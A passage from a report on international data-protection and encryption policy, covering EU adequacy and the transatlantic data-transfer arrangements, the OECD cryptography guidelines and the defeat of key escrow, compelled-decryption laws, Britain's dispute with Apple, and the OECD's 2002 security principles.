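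European lawmakers also borrowed from the United States. In *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard*, Rustad and Koenig argue that foreign companies and governments adopt European rules (the "Brussels Effect"), but that European rules also draw on American law (the "D.C. Effect"). They trace the GDPR's duty to report data breaches, its collective lawsuits and its deterrent fines to American law. Their argument is convincing on breach reporting, which American states required years before the GDPR, but less convincing on fines, because the EU has been able to fine companies a percentage of their turnover under competition law since 1962.

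### How large the fines have been

In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion. This was still the largest privacy fine in July 2026, according to *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know* (2026). In May 2025 the same authority fined TikTok €530 million. Both cases mainly concerned the export of Europeans' data, Meta's to the United States and TikTok's to China.

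Companies can end up paying less than the fine first announced. In July 2019 the British regulator, which was then applying the GDPR, said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million for exposing customers' data. In October 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million. Meta and TikTok challenged their fines in court. Even so, European regulators have used their powers, whereas Australia's courts took 37 years to impose a first penalty.

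Privacy regulators have also become normal outside Europe. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021) compared ten international privacy frameworks and found that almost all require or recommend a supervisory authority. Cullen International (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions, including China, India, Kenya and the United States, and found that in ten a single data protection authority enforced the rules.

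### Adequacy, step by step

The EU exerts much of its influence abroad through adequacy, the rule that personal data may flow freely to a foreign country only if the EU judges that country's data protection good enough. Companies can still send data to countries without that approval, but they need safeguards, usually contract terms approved by the European Commission, or must qualify for narrow exceptions. This is expensive for countries that trade heavily with Europe. The Australian Law Reform Commission argued in *International privacy protection* that Australia had to meet international expectations of privacy so that its organisations would not be at a disadvantage.

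The Commission, the EU's executive, makes the assessment under Article 45 of the GDPR. It examines the country's privacy law, its respect for the rule of law, the access that police and intelligence services have to data, and whether an independent regulator exists and works in practice. It also considers international commitments, and membership of Convention 108 counts in a country's favour. Since a 2015 court ruling, the country's protection has had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. To adopt a decision, the Commission publishes a draft, obtains an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators sit, and gets approval from a committee of member states. It must review each decision at least every four years, and the Court of Justice can annul a decision.

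Japan shows what a country might change to pass. Greenleaf (2018), in *Asian Data Privacy Laws*, rated the principles in Japan's 2003 law as "OECD basics or less" and found that in seven years the ministries responsible for enforcement had made seven recommendations to companies and issued no compliance orders. The ministries could not issue fines. A Tokyo court held in 2007 that a breach of the law gave the victim no right to damages. By the four tests, Japan had written the principles into law and given ministries some power, but the ministries hardly used it.

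Amendments to Japan's privacy law that took full effect in May 2017 moved enforcement to the new independent commission, made people's rights to see and correct their data explicit, and limited transfers of data abroad. During the talks with the EU, Japan's regulator added Supplementary Rules for data arriving from Europe. These treated more kinds of data as sensitive and ended an exemption for short-lived records. Companies that claimed to have made data anonymous had to ensure that nobody could reverse the process. Companies could also no longer pass European data to an American company merely because it held a certificate under the APEC scheme.

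The Commission adopted its decision on 23 January 2019. Since then a French travel agent has been able to send bookings to a hotel in Osaka as easily as to one in Madrid, without special contract terms. Japan recognised the EU's protection the same day, and a trade agreement between the two took effect nine days later.

Greenleaf doubted the decision while it was still a draft, because the new regulator had no record of enforcement, it was unclear whether the Supplementary Rules were binding, and the rules did not protect data collected in Japan. The Osaka hotel therefore had to give the French agent's customers some protections that it did not owe a Japanese guest who booked directly. Japan later removed part of this difference. An amendment in force since April 2022 extended a concession made for Europeans to everybody's data by abolishing the time limit in the general law.

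Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, emphasises that adequacy gave the EU leverage but that the Commission negotiated country by country and applied the standard flexibly. The Japanese case fits this description, since the Commission obtained real changes but accepted separate rules for European data when it could have insisted on a new statute.

### Three arrangements with the United States

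The United States could not have passed the adequacy test as a whole, because it has no general privacy law. In July 2000 the Commission approved a narrower arrangement called Safe Harbor. A company could receive European data if it publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles based loosely on the directive. If it broke the promise, the FTC could accuse it of deception. More than 2,000 companies had joined by 2010, but by then, according to Bygrave, there was considerable evidence that the scheme gave little real protection, including a 2008 study that found widespread non-compliance.

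Safe Harbor ended because the American government could get access to the data, not because companies had broken their promises. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was obtaining data from large internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country that did not protect it from surveillance. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbor. On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the approval. It held that giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

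The replacement, Privacy Shield, began in July 2016. The American government gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. Schrems brought a further challenge, and on 16 July 2020 the court annulled Privacy Shield too. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not an independent tribunal and could not give binding orders to the intelligence services.

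The court left the Commission's standard contract terms in place, but said that exporters using them had to check whether the destination country's law made them ineffective. Meta kept sending Facebook data to the United States under such terms and was fined €1.2 billion. This was Europe's largest privacy fine, and it resulted mainly from US surveillance laws that Meta had no power to change.

In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect data only where necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind those agencies. On that basis the Commission approved the current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. As before, companies join by making a public promise that the FTC can enforce.

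Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies still collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, but it judged American law as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The removals left the board, which helps to supervise the new safeguards, without a quorum. In October 2025 Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had annulled both earlier arrangements.

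The three arrangements had a limited effect on American law. Companies that joined took on duties they could otherwise have avoided, and two presidents changed the rules for intelligence agencies partly to satisfy European judges. But even the EU's market power has not been enough to get Congress to pass a general privacy statute.

### The dispute over credit

Greenleaf (2013), in *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws*, counted 99 countries with data privacy laws by mid-2013. His count reached 128 in September 2018 and 172 on 15 March 2025. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, calculates that an average of 5.4 countries a year have passed a first law since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted only 144 countries in January 2025, perhaps partly because Greenleaf includes separate legal jurisdictions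 such as the Cayman Islands.

Most of these countries are not members of the OECD, and its guidelines were only one model available to them. In its 2011 history, the OECD called the guidelines "a remarkable success", chiefly because of their influence on national laws and model codes. It admitted that their influence on the 1995 directive was "less clear". Bygrave agreed that the guidelines had been very influential in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, but he named the directive as the leading trendsetter and benchmark worldwide. He saw clear traces of it in the laws of Dubai, Malaysia and Macau. Argentina modelled its 2000 law on the directive and on Spanish legislation.

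To measure the difference, Greenleaf identified ten features that the directive required and the 1980 OECD guidelines did not, including an independent regulator, limits on data exports, extra protection for sensitive data, and deletion of data that an organisation no longer needs. He then counted how many each privacy law contained. In 2011 he examined 33 of the 39 laws then in force outside Europe, and they averaged about seven. In 2018 all 128 laws worldwide averaged at least seven. The twenty largest economies outside Europe with such a law averaged six, so economic weight may have given some governments more freedom to depart from the European model.

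A law with seven of these features can't have been copied from the 1980 guidelines alone, which contain none of them. Greenleaf's comparison is strong evidence that the OECD text by itself doesn't explain modern privacy law. The CNIL's *The European model* gives more recent examples of direct borrowing. The Republic of Congo's 2019 law combines the GDPR with an older EU directive on electronic communications, and China's 2021 law contains a clause on data exports that closely resembles adequacy. The CNIL is a European regulator and has an interest in showing European influence, but the similarities are specific enough to be hard to explain as coincidence.

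The scores are much weaker evidence on where the other rules came from. Greenleaf's ten features exclude the basic principles on collection, purpose, accuracy, security and access, because the guidelines, Convention 108 and the directive all share them. A legislator who copied the purpose rule from the directive in 2005 was using an idea that the OECD had helped to publicise 25 years earlier, and comparing clauses can't show whether the idea would have spread as far without the OECD. A "European" feature in a foreign law also may not have come from Europe. Australia and New Zealand both had privacy commissioners before the directive. The scores measure only what statutes say, and Japan's ministries show that a statute may have little effect in practice.

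New Zealand's 2010 amendment shows how difficult it can be to separate the OECD's influence from the EU's. The amendment used the OECD's principles in its test for blocking data transfers to third countries. Parliament passed it largely because the EU wanted assurance that European data would not be sent on through New Zealand to places without protection, and much of the motive was the prospect of easier trade with Europe. The European Commission found New Zealand's protection adequate in December 2012.

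Convention 108 is the best guide to what would have happened without the OECD guidelines. European governments would still have had the convention, and very probably the directive. The OECD's distinct contribution was to get countries outside Europe, above all the United States, to agree, and to give Australia, New Zealand and Canada a text to build on. Greenleaf doubts that the OECD can contribute much more. In questions for a 2019 panel, published by the Global Privacy Assembly, he asked how guidelines that had barely moved towards higher standards in 40 years could lead anywhere.

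### The free flow of data

The guidelines also aimed to keep data moving between countries. The OECD's own 2011 history describes them as successful in influencing legislation but "less successful" in encouraging countries to balance protecting data against preventing barriers to its flow. Australia, New Zealand and Canada had passed laws that presumed free flow, while Japan and Korea generally prohibited transfers without consent. According to Greenleaf, most privacy laws outside Europe restricted data exports by 2016.

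Under the guidelines' bargain, governments would protect personal data and let it flow freely between countries. A government could easily write the protection into its own law, but free flow required it to give up control over data leaving the country, and nobody could hold it to that promise. The EU succeeded among its members because the 1995 directive legally required them to protect data and barred them from blocking transfers to one another on privacy grounds. The directive allowed free transfer to the rest of the world only where the data would be protected.

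The amount of trade the barriers prevented is harder to estimate. Bygrave reports that early European export restrictions mostly had a negligible effect on actual data flows, and that there was little solid evidence for American accusations of protectionism. The later fines on Meta and TikTok show that the restrictions can now be costly, but they do not measure lost trade.

The dispute with the United States also exposed a gap in the 1980 text. The guidelines allow exceptions to all eight principles for national sovereignty, national security and public policy, and the only limits are that the exceptions should be few and made known to the public. A country could therefore observe the guidelines and still let its intelligence services collect data from companies with few limits. Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield were struck down because of such collection.

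On 14 December 2022, the 38 OECD countries and the EU adopted a Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities. Its seven principles cover access by police and intelligence services. Access must have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and prior approval, with stricter approval rules for more intrusive access. Agencies must handle the data securely, governments must be open about the legal framework, independent bodies must oversee the agencies, and individuals must have effective redress.

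Like the guidelines, the declaration is not legally binding, and governments drew its principles from their existing laws and practices. The principle on redress lets a government refuse to tell people whether their data was obtained. The American review court, which President Biden had created two months earlier, likewise neither confirms nor denies that complainants were under surveillance. It tells them only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which.

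## What the 1997 cryptography guidelines settled and what encryption law became

The safeguards in the 2022 declaration on government access matter only if a company can read the data it holds. When customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, an agency with a valid court order gets data that the company can't decrypt. OECD governments argued over this problem in 1996 and 1997, and the cryptography guidelines they adopted let each government decide whether to demand access. Most members have since dropped their restrictions on using encryption. Some, including Britain and Australia, have also passed laws that let them order companies to help investigators read encrypted data.

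### Encryption and key escrow

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure and a key, in effect a very long number, to make text unreadable without the right key. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

Cryptography was almost entirely a government activity until the 1970s. By the early 1990s, companies were building encryption into ordinary software, and no US law stopped people from using it within the country. But the government controlled exports, and in the mid-1990s it generally allowed companies to export only products with 40-bit keys. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history that draws on interviews with participants, manufacturers often made only the weaker version to avoid producing one for each market. The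 export rules therefore weakened encryption inside the United States too.

President Clinton's administration wanted Americans to have strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed key escrow, a scheme in which a third party stores a copy of a decryption key for the authorities to obtain under legal process. The first product, the Clipper chip for telephones, would prevent business competitors from listening in on calls, but federal agencies would hold the keys and release them to investigators with a court order. Stewart Baker, then general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), recalled Vice-President Al Gore saying that the scheme "elegantly addresses the issue".

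In July 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. It now preferred the name "key recovery", since customers who lost a key could also get it back. In October Gore offered to let software companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery. Their licences would last six months, and the government could decline to renew them if a company made no progress. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and membership later passed fifty.

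Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists warned in May 1997 that systems with key recovery were inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same systems without it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that government access to keys would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, according to a chronology published by the W3C, the web's main standards body. The whole American encryption market was worth at most $1 billion in 1996.

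### Why the administration needed other governments

Key escrow had little chance of succeeding in one country alone. If a bank in Frankfurt could choose between an American encryption product that left a copy of the key where American investigators could obtain it and a German product that did not, it would probably buy the German one. This choice was realistic because the German company Siemens was advertising a system much stronger than anything American companies could export. Criminals could also choose products without key escrow.

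If other governments also required escrow, the American product would no longer be at a disadvantage. The idea of bringing in the OECD came from Washington. Baker, who had left the NSA for a law firm, called the OECD's first expert meeting "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers" and linked it to American companies' complaints about export controls, according to the IEEE's *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography* (1996).

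In November 1996 the US State Department sent more specific instructions to David Aaron, the US ambassador to the OECD (*Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies*, 1996). He was to promote "a global key recovery architecture", seek endorsement of the guidelines the OECD was drafting, and win acceptance of the principle that public safety required timely access to encrypted material, including across borders. He was also to assure other governments that the United States had no "preconceived solution", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the instructions.

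### The negotiation

The OECD's expert group began work in early 1996 under Norman Reaburn of the Australian Attorney-General's Department. It had more than 100 participants from trade and foreign ministries, police and security agencies, data protection authorities and business, according to a press release from the OECD (1997). Experts on privacy and consumer protection also took part.

Britain and France supported the American proposal, according to Markoff's New York Times report, *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet* (1997). France already had a law that required users of strong encryption to take part in such a system, but had not finished writing the rules. Britain was circulating a plan to allow only officially licensed encryption. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the proposal. Japan had resisted at first but seemed to be moving towards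 support. Germany's interior ministry favoured some restrictions, but its justice and economics ministries opposed them.

Some of the opposition came from governments' own studies. In October 1996 Gerald Walsh, a former deputy head of Australia's security service, advised the Australian government against legislating for key escrow. *Cryptography and Liberty*, a survey by the civil liberties groups in the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, quotes his report as finding that encryption was not yet significantly hampering investigations and that companies holding other people's keys would face a high risk of corruption. Statewatch's *EU: OECD rejects US-UK-France plan* reports that a Danish government committee concluded in April 1997, just after the guidelines appeared, that a ban on encryption would be unenforceable and that criminals would find other ways to communicate. The committee was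 still willing to consider voluntary key deposit.

Civil liberties groups campaigned outside the talks and had some access to them. In September 1996 a coalition of them called on the OECD to support the free use of cryptography. *OECD Cryptography Policy Guidelines* (1997), a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), records a conference in Paris at which cryptographers and privacy advocates made the same case. Michael Kirby, who had chaired the expert group on the privacy guidelines, spoke there. Critics also accused the United States of "policy laundering", or getting an international body to recommend a policy that is unpopular at home and then citing the recommendation to support it. The charge had some basis, since by March 1997 the administration was circulating a draft bill in Congress to set up domestic key escrow.

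By February 1997 the draft neither favoured nor opposed key recovery, according to a Reuters story that Young (1997) forwarded to a mailing list. The Council adopted the guidelines on 27 March.

### A permission that nobody can breach

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) sets out its compromise on escrow in the sixth of its eight principles. The principle begins "National cryptography policies may allow lawful access to plaintext, or cryptographic keys", and adds that such policies must respect the other principles "to the greatest extent possible". According to the explanation below it, the principle does not imply that governments "should, or should not, initiate legislation" on access.

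The cryptography guidelines allow governments to pass access laws but don't recommend it, so neither passing one nor declining to breaches them. By contrast, a member with no privacy law in 1990 had failed to do what the Council recommended in the privacy guidelines, even though nobody could penalise it.

The requirement to respect the other principles is less strict than it looks, because those principles have exceptions of their own. Under the principle on choice, users should have a right to choose any cryptographic method, "subject to applicable law", so a parliament can remove a method from that right by banning it. The guidelines also say that this principle should not be taken as a call for laws restricting choice, and that controls should be no more than essential, but each government judges for itself what is essential. The preamble makes all the guidelines subject to national law,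 and the guidelines do not cover governments' own protection of information for national security.

The more specific provisions are easier to test, because a government could plainly violate them. Anyone who seeks access should have a legal right to the plaintext. The authorities should record the process so that others can review it, and publish clear conditions of access. Without the holder's consent, they should not obtain a key that serves only to establish identity, since anyone with that key could impersonate the holder. These rules govern how a government obtains access but leave it to decide whether to demand access.

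Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who sat on an OECD advisory group, told Markoff that member countries had "explicitly rejected" the American proposal and chosen voluntary, market-driven development. Baker, who had been on the American delegation, thought the United States had probably done better at "raising consciousness" than at getting language that anyone could treat as an endorsement of key recovery. Both agreed that the administration had failed to win that endorsement, but Baker's reading is closer to the text, because the members did not reject escrow itself and even wrote that key management systems "could provide a basis for a possible solution". An American trade association criticised the OECD for leaving governments that option.

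An official at the European Commission said of the guidelines at the time that "anybody can interpret parts of them in their own way". That latitude probably allowed countries as far apart as France and Finland to agree. It may also help explain why none of the OECD's five reviews found a reason to change the text.

### Opposite policies under the same text

Nine months after adopting the guidelines, the OECD held a workshop on them in Paris, with 18 of its 29 members and 12 other economies taking part. Several governments cited the guidelines approvingly. Australia announced by email that it had just adopted them as the basis of its policy, and Sweden and Estonia were taking them into account in policies they were drafting. The OECD's *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography Policy* (1998) shows that the governments' policies had little in common. The right-hand column below gives the part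 of the guidelines each government could have relied on.

| Country | Policy in December 1997 | Support in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Strong national opposition to escrow and lawful access; as little legislation as possible | Users should be able to choose any method |
| Canada | Free use with no key deposit; permits for exports of strong customised products; policy under review | Policies "may", and so need not, allow access |
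| Sweden | Free use and import; plans for voluntary key deposit and for access to deposited keys | Access is allowed if it respects the other principles |
| France | Encrypting for confidentiality generally required authorisation, unless a licensed third party managed the keys | Choice is "subject to applicable law" |
| United States | Free use at home, export controls, and support for key recovery | Key management systems as "a possible solution" |

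Participants found "no major failings" in the guidelines but accepted that members still balanced the principles differently. They also noted "great caution" among governments about discussing international co-operation or the alignment of policies. Co-operation was the guidelines' eighth principle, and a main reason for writing them had been to make national policies compatible. Within a year the guidelines were being cited, but governments had not used them to settle their differences.

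### What defeated key escrow

The US government gave up on key escrow around the same time. To find out why, Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people who had been involved for interviews and, in early 2021, interviewed the 11 who agreed. They tested four explanations from earlier writing on the subject.

The first possible reason was that cryptographic knowledge had spread too far to control. Anyone had been able to use Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, since 1991. But it was so hard to use that few people did, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "background noise". The second was the courts. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that software source code was speech protected by the constitution, which threatened the export controls. McConnell said the court cases never came up as relevant to the policy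 in briefings to senior officials, but a former NSA technical director considered the rulings the main reason the policy ended. The third was Congress, but it was deadlocked, and none of its bills for or against encryption controls became law.

Most of the interviewees instead pointed to industry. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would not trust products whose keys the American authorities could obtain, so escrow would end America's lead in software. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Baker suspected that the argument was weaker than it sounded, because companies could have stored keys in each customer's own country. But he said that nobody in government could refute it, since nobody relied on the NSA for market studies.

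Two interviewees, Rotenberg and Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the OECD guidelines had been particularly influential in Washington. Both had campaigned against escrow and Rotenberg had advised the OECD, so they had reasons to remember the guidelines as important. Still, the guidelines could plausibly have mattered, because industry's argument depended on other countries refusing to adopt escrow. After March 1997, companies could point to a document in which 29 governments had declined to endorse it. In October the European Commission went further and warned that key access schemes could discourage people from doing business online.

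The guidelines recorded a disagreement that already existed, however. Walsh had advised Australia against escrow five months earlier. If the OECD had never discussed the American plan, Finland and Denmark would hardly have adopted it, and American companies would have made the same complaint with somewhat less evidence. The guidelines therefore probably contributed modestly to the end of escrow and may have hastened it. An endorsement of escrow might have had a larger effect. A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields suggested that broad support from other governments could have helped the administration win over Congress. These judgments concern a decision that nobody has fully documented, and they rest largely on what 11 people remembered more than 20 years later.

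### Strong encryption becomes the default

Export controls on encryption outlasted escrow. The main international agreement on exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which participating states co-ordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. In December 1998 its 33 members freed products with keys of up to 56 bits from control, but they also set a 64-bit limit for mass-market software, which had been exempt. They did not lift that limit until December 2000. Most of the 33 were OECD members that had agreed, less than two years before the 1998 decision, to avoid "unjustified obstacles" to trade in the name of cryptography policy. The new restriction suggests that the guidelines were not driving export policy.

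France changed its policy in January 1999, when Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people would be free to use encryption. The government raised the limit for unrestricted use to 128 bits that March, and a 2004 law states that the use of cryptography is free. A 1994 Belgian law required government access to cryptography, but Belgium amended it in December 1997 to allow free use, according to EPIC's *International Cryptography Policy*.

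In 1998 the United States stopped demanding key recovery plans from companies in return for permission to export 56-bit products. New rules in January 2000 allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most of the world, generally after a one-time review. The timing fits the commercial explanation, because official advisers had reported in 1998 that business customers would not buy software without encryption and that the controls were helping German, Swiss, Israeli and other competitors.

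For years after that, most people still had little encryption on their phones or in their messages. Apple began encrypting the contents of iPhones by default in 2014, which meant it could no longer unlock them for the police. In April 2016 WhatsApp, with a billion users, finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, and Facebook Messenger made it the default in December 2023. Jarvis and Martin think Snowden's 2013 revelations pushed American companies in this direction because the companies needed to show foreign customers some independence from the US government. This is roughly the market-driven development that the guidelines' third principle calls for, but companies had strong commercial reasons to add encryption regardless of the guidelines.

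### Laws that compel access

Governments that gave up escrow still wanted access to encrypted data. At the Paris workshop, a Swiss official had suggested that for stored data they could instead make people help with decryption or make suspects hand over their keys. When Jospin announced free use of encryption in 1999, he also promised criminal penalties for people who refused to give the courts a readable version of encrypted documents. France legislated for these penalties in 2001.

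Britain made a similar exchange. The Electronic Communications Act 2000 barred ministers from using their powers under that act to impose key escrow. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, passed the same year, allowed the authorities to order a person to hand over a key or a readable copy of encrypted data, though this power only came into force in 2007. Refusing can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

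Companies that use end-to-end encryption may have no key to hand over, so as it spread, governments sought power over the design of services. Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice. According to an article quoted in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026), this notice can require a company to change its services to make investigations easier. It can require the company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

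Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with ministerial approval, order it to build a new one. A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of about A$10 million. The act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", which it defines as one affecting a whole class of technology. Technology companies objected that a change meant for one suspect's device could endanger other people's. The annual reports for the first years record dozens of voluntary requests and no order to build a new ability, though companies may be more willing to help when they know an order could follow.

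Australia had based its policy on the OECD guidelines in 1997, and it could pass the 2018 act without renouncing them because the sixth principle permits access laws. The guidelines probably did little to bring about the legislation in Australia or Britain. Britain was already proposing controls in March 1997, before the Council adopted the text, and its later acts responded to police needs and changes in technology. By the four tests, lawful access became law in both countries, backed by penalties or court orders, but the OECD had only permitted that result.

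### Britain's dispute with Apple

The most prominent use of the British power concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage. It keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025 press reports revealed that the government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people elsewhere could still turn it on as of 21 November 2026.

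The American government, which had promoted key escrow in the 1990s, took Apple's side. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern". Gabbard announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but press reports that October described a new notice limited to British users.

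Apple challenged the government. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals also filed a complaint in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple one. Alexander Martin reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that the judges rejected the claim that confirmation would damage national security. American politicians and unnamed British officials had already made the notice public.

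The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the government has not published the notice. A full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, unless the government withdraws or settles. A spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and judges.

Britain's secrecy is hard to reconcile with the OECD guidelines, under which governments should publish the conditions of lawful access and any national controls on cryptography. The government could reply that the 2016 act is public and that only its application to Apple was secret. No OECD body can rule on that reply. The claimants could go to a tribunal because Parliament had created one in 2000, in the same act that introduced compulsory disclosure of keys.

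### The European Union's proposals

The EU has moved away from requiring access to encrypted messages, at least for now. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. It would have allowed authorities to order services to scan private messages for abuse material, including end-to-end encrypted ones. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

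They still disagreed about everything else that people send. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported in June, from leaked documents, that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to let services choose to scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects. A sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiators had also not agreed whether scanning could look for previously unknown images and for attempts to groom children, or whether a judge had to approve it.

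A temporary regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 lets services scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. Parliament had voted that month to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from it, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The exclusion in the permanent regulation will be final only when the Council and Parliament adopt the whole text. Their next round of talks was due on 8 December 2026.

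## How the 2002 security principles passed into standards and statutes

In July 2002 the OECD adopted nine principles for the security of information systems and networks. Governments had disagreed in 1997 about who should be able to read encrypted data, but none opposed computer security, and the principles were general enough for anyone to accept. The UN General Assembly repeated them within five months, and an international standard cited them in 2005. Laws in the United States and Europe now require much of what the principles recommend, and some carry fines in the millions of euros. There is little evidence that the drafters of these laws worked from the OECD text.

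### From system owners to every user

The OECD's first security guidelines, the *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems* (1992), came from an expert group under Michael Kirby, who had also chaired the group on privacy. They aimed to protect people who rely on information systems from harm caused by data being unavailable, reaching the wrong people, or being inaccurate or incomplete. They also urged governments to legislate on subjects including penalties for misusing information systems, liability for security failures, the jurisdiction of courts over foreign cases, and extradition. They called for accessible means of redress for people whose rights had been harmed.

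The OECD reviewed these guidelines in 1997 and left them unchanged. The next review was due in 2002, but the OECD began it right after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The transcript of the FTC's *Consumer Information Security Workshop* (2002) describes the drafting. Joseph Alhadeff of Oracle, who led the business delegation, said that in 1997 people still thought of the internet as one very large closed system. Orson Swindle, the FTC commissioner who led the American delegation, was appalled that a page or two of principles came with an explanatory memorandum of 17 or 18 pages. The group dropped the memorandum and moved its target date from May 2003 to September 2002. The Council adopted the text in July 2002.

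The OECD's *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems and Networks* (2002) introduced the idea of a "culture of security", in which people think about security while they build and use systems, not only afterwards. The guidelines apply to all "participants", down to individual users. Swindle wanted a text that would suit both a three-year-old at a home computer and Bill Gates, and hoped that caution online would become as automatic as looking both ways before crossing a street. The guidelines no longer include the request for laws on liability, penalties and redress, and instead call for governments to adopt or amend "policies, practices, measures and procedures".

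Under the second principle, "All participants are responsible for the security of information systems and networks", each in a way that suits its role. If criminals take over a home computer through a software flaw and use it to attack a bank, then the bank, the software company, the internet provider and the computer's owner share the responsibility, and the guidelines don't help to divide the loss among them. The sixth principle calls for participants to conduct risk assessments but doesn't specify how often, by what method or for whose inspection.

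The drafters left these questions open on purpose. Alhadeff said the OECD was the wrong place to write instructions for security professionals, and business did not want laws tied to particular technologies. Swindle thought the drafters might have succeeded if readers found the principles unremarkable.

The guidelines were worded generally enough to fit opposing views about who should carry the burden of security. At a forum in Oslo in October 2003, Marc Rotenberg of EPIC argued that it should fall on whoever can best reduce the risk, such as a seller who knows where its products have defects. Swindle replied that users should be responsible for keeping their computers safe, as motorists are for their cars (OECD 2004).

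### The United Nations version

On 20 December 2002 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 57/239, *Creation of a global culture of cybersecurity* (2003). Its annex lists nine elements with the same names as the OECD principles, in the same order and often in the same words. The resolution refers only to the work of "relevant international and regional organizations" and never names the OECD, but the two lists match too closely to have been written independently.

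The UN text changed a few details. It calls for "periodic" risk assessments, which is slightly stricter. It is weaker on security design because it omits the OECD's statement that security should be a fundamental element of all products. It also stresses the transfer of technology to developing countries, which the OECD text does not mention.

The resolution brought principles agreed by 30 governments to 191, but it created no duties. The General Assembly "takes note" of the elements and "invites" states to take them into account, which even a country with no security law could do. Two later resolutions, in December 2003 and December 2009, covered the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and reviews of national efforts. The second included a voluntary self-assessment questionnaire for governments.

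### The principles in an international standard

Companies were more likely to encounter the principles in ISO/IEC 27001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in October 2005. It is a management-system standard, which means that it sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process such as security, and auditors can certify organisations that meet them. Its first edition arranged the work in a repeating cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. A hospital, for example, would identify the threats to its patient records and choose protective measures (plan), put them into operation and train its staff (do), audit the results (check), and correct what had failed (act).

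The standard's introduction describes this cycle as reflecting the OECD's 2002 principles. An annex in the final draft, which ISO (2005) put to a vote that June, matches seven of the nine principles to stages of the cycle.

| OECD principle | Stage of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Do |
| Responsibility | Do |
| Response | Mainly Check and Act |
| Risk assessment | Plan, then again in Check |
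| Security design and implementation | Plan and Do |
| Security management | All four |
| Reassessment | Check and Act |
| Ethics; democracy | Neither appears |

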